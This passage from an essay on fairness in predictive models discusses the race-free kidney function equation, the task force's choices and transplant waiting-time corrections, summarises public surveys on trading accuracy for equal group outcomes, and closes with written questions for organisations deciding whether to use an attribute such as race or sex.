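Deleting the adjustment nearly doubled the median error for Black patients. Refitting the whole equation avoided that by making the estimates less accurate for everyone else. The task force said the consequences of the new equation "do not disproportionately affect any one group".

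The errors are now about the same size in both groups, but they go in opposite directions. A Black patient and a white patient with equally healthy kidneys would typically get estimates about 7.5 points apart, compared with about 3 under the old equation. The old equation was therefore better at giving equal estimates for equally healthy kidneys. But a low estimate can help a Black patient join the transplant list sooner. It can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or turn away a kidney donor. Choosing between these errors means weighing some patients' interests against others', which requires more than expertise in kidneys.

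Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation already led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. Williams also cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would no longer count as having chronic kidney disease. Many are presumably close to the cut-off, so the number overstates the harm, but some could miss treatment they need. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites another study in which creatinine-based estimates were more biased and less accurate when the equation omitted race.

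Another criticism is that some task force members were assessing their own work. Powe and Lesley Inker both belonged to the task force and led the research behind the new equation it recommended. Few people have the necessary expertise, so some overlap was hard to avoid.

Other professionals chose differently. The European laboratory federation kept the old equation without the adjustment for Black patients, partly because Europe has fewer of them, according to *CYSTATIN C*. This option, in the middle row of the table, is the least accurate for Black patients.

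Keeping sex in the equation has drawbacks too. The equation uses sex assigned at birth, and its male and female values may both be wrong for a transgender patient whose muscle mass has changed with hormone treatment. ADLM quotes a laboratory expert who asks how to calculate the estimate for transgender patients and those who decline to state their sex. The task force also recommended wider use of cystatin C, a blood test that depends less on race, age and sex. In 2021, only about 2% of US laboratories could run the test themselves.

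The task force could only make recommendations, but in June 2022 the national transplant network required race-free estimates for new patients on the kidney list. Transplant centres also had to restore waiting time to Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted the results at one centre in April 2024. Of 274 eligible patients, 109 regained a median of 1.7 years, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Most of the others had already left the list or received a transplant, and nine had died. Patients who moved up the list did so ahead of others who were also waiting, and the study did not measure survival.

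### What the public thinks

The people affected by a decision live with its consequences and may notice problems that experts miss, as the patients discussing SendOff did. But a majority may favour its own interests, and most people have little idea how much an attribute changes a prediction.

*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) surveyed 2,157 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The surveys covered decisions about bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. In the first full survey, 485 people each considered one of these decisions and rated how fair it would be to use various facts about a person. One of these facts was gender, used to decide who is eligible for a loan or, in the hospital case, who gets extra care to prevent readmission.

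Albach scored agreement from 0, when answers split evenly between fair, neutral and unfair, to 1, when everyone gives the same answer. Agreement about gender was 0.57 for loans and 0.11 for hospital care. For example, a split of 87%, 8% and 5% would score about 0.57, and a split of 56%, 27% and 17% about 0.11. The scores suggest that people have a fairly settled view about gender in lending but not in hospital care, although only about 80 people answered for each decision and the sample was mostly young, white and male. The scores don't show which answer was most popular.

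Respondents also said whether each fact was relevant, private, reliable and so on. These answers correctly predicted, 82% of the time, whether they would call its use fair or unfair. Relevance was usually the best single predictor, and in a later survey, whether people thought the fact increased accuracy predicted their answers almost as well. People therefore seem to accept using an attribute because it is relevant or improves accuracy, a reason US lending law rejects for sex. But people may also call a fact relevant because they already consider it fair to use.

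In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked how much accuracy people would give up for more equal results. They recruited 1,975 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each made 12 choices between two algorithms for lending, insurance or healthcare. One algorithm ignored protected attributes and was more accurate, while the other affected groups equally.

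Participants chose the equal-impact algorithm in 55% of lending cases and 52% of healthcare cases. Support was 65% when it reduced accuracy by 5 percentage points and 39% when it reduced accuracy by 20. Democrats chose it about twice as often as Republicans (66% and 33%), and women chose it more often than men (62% and 49%).

In a second experiment, 594 people saw more concrete figures about loans. In one version, the more accurate algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the other wrongly refused 15 of each. Across all versions, support for equal impact fell from 83% when it reduced accuracy by 2 points to 15% when it reduced accuracy by 15. Support rose from 29% when the gap between women and men was 4 points to 73% when the gap was 20.

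Both experiments assumed that the model without gender was more accurate. But a model that uses gender can be slightly more accurate, as in Coots and colleagues' audit of a US online lender. Participants never saw such a model, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would let a lender use gender.

A legislature can use surveys to learn how much accuracy people would trade for smaller gaps between groups, and whether a rule is likely to survive a change of government. Popularity does not make a rule fair, however, and surveys cannot establish what a troponin level means in a woman.

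### Questions to answer in writing

An organisation that wants to use or exclude an attribute should publish its answers to the questions below. Good answers would show the legislature the disadvantages of a legal ban on using sex, but they would not entitle a lender to break the ban.

1. What does the attribute stand in for, and can we measure that instead? Sex partly stands in for muscle mass in the kidney equation, and cystatin C reduces the need for it. The San Francisco laboratory only gave the race adjustment a new name.
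2. How large are the errors for each group, and in which direction, if we keep the attribute, delete it or refit the model without it? For Black kidney patients, deleting race from the old equation caused about twice the error of refitting.
3. Which decisions depend on the result, and whom does each kind of error harm? The same low kidney estimate can speed up a transplant and reduce a drug dose.
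4. Which groups outside the legal list might the model harm, and whom did we ask? None of the 73 healthcare studies considered limited English, but patients at Stanford raised it in a one-hour discussion.
5. Who recorded the attribute, and what happens to people who do not fit the categories? Study staff guessed the ethnicity of some kidney patients, and the new equation has no separate values for transgender patients.
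6. Who made the decision, and did they build the model or stand to profit from it? Two members of the kidney task force had helped to develop the equation it chose.
7. Who will check the effects, when, and with what records? More than a third of the Black patients eligible for extra waiting time at one transplant centre missed out because they lacked old laboratory results.
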